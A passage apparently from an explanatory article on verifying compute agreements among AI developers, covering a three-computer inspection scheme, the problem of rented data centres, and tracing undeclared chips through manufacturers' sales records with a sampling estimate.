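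Cankaya's design would reduce how much the companies have to trust any one inspector. At least three separate computers examine the records, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the checker and one by a third party. The system releases a result only if all of them produce the same one. In an agreement among six companies, the five not being inspected could jointly choose the second computer, and a university or government laboratory could supply the third. A company could still stall by making its own computer produce a different result, so repeated mismatches would have to trigger an investigation.

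Developers that rent their chips can't promise access to equipment that belongs to someone else. A device to check Anthropic's work at Colossus 2 would sit in the building of SpaceXAI, a rival, and be connected to SpaceXAI's cables. The owners of the data centres would have to sign the agreement too, or at least accept the checks in their rental contracts.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of this equipment can monitor a chip it isn't connected to. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that Cankaya's design needs trustworthy chip tracking to work. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but thought the solutions were more political than technical.

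To find undeclared chips, an inspector should start from the manufacturers' sales records and check where the chips are now. Picking serial numbers from a company's own register and finding every chip in its place shows only that the declared chips exist. Suppose Nvidia has sold a million chips to the companies in an agreement and their cloud suppliers, and 20,000 of them are missing from the companies' registers. An inspector who traced 150 of the million at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the 20,000 missing chips were GB200s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks.

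Google designs its own chips and competes with the companies that would want to see its figures, so a neutral body should probably hold the register. Sales records also become less reliable once chips change hands. A developer could rent chips from a cloud company outside the agreement, perhaps through another firm, and the records would list the chips under someone else's name. To connect them with the developer, the parties would probably need the rental contract or an employee who had seen it.
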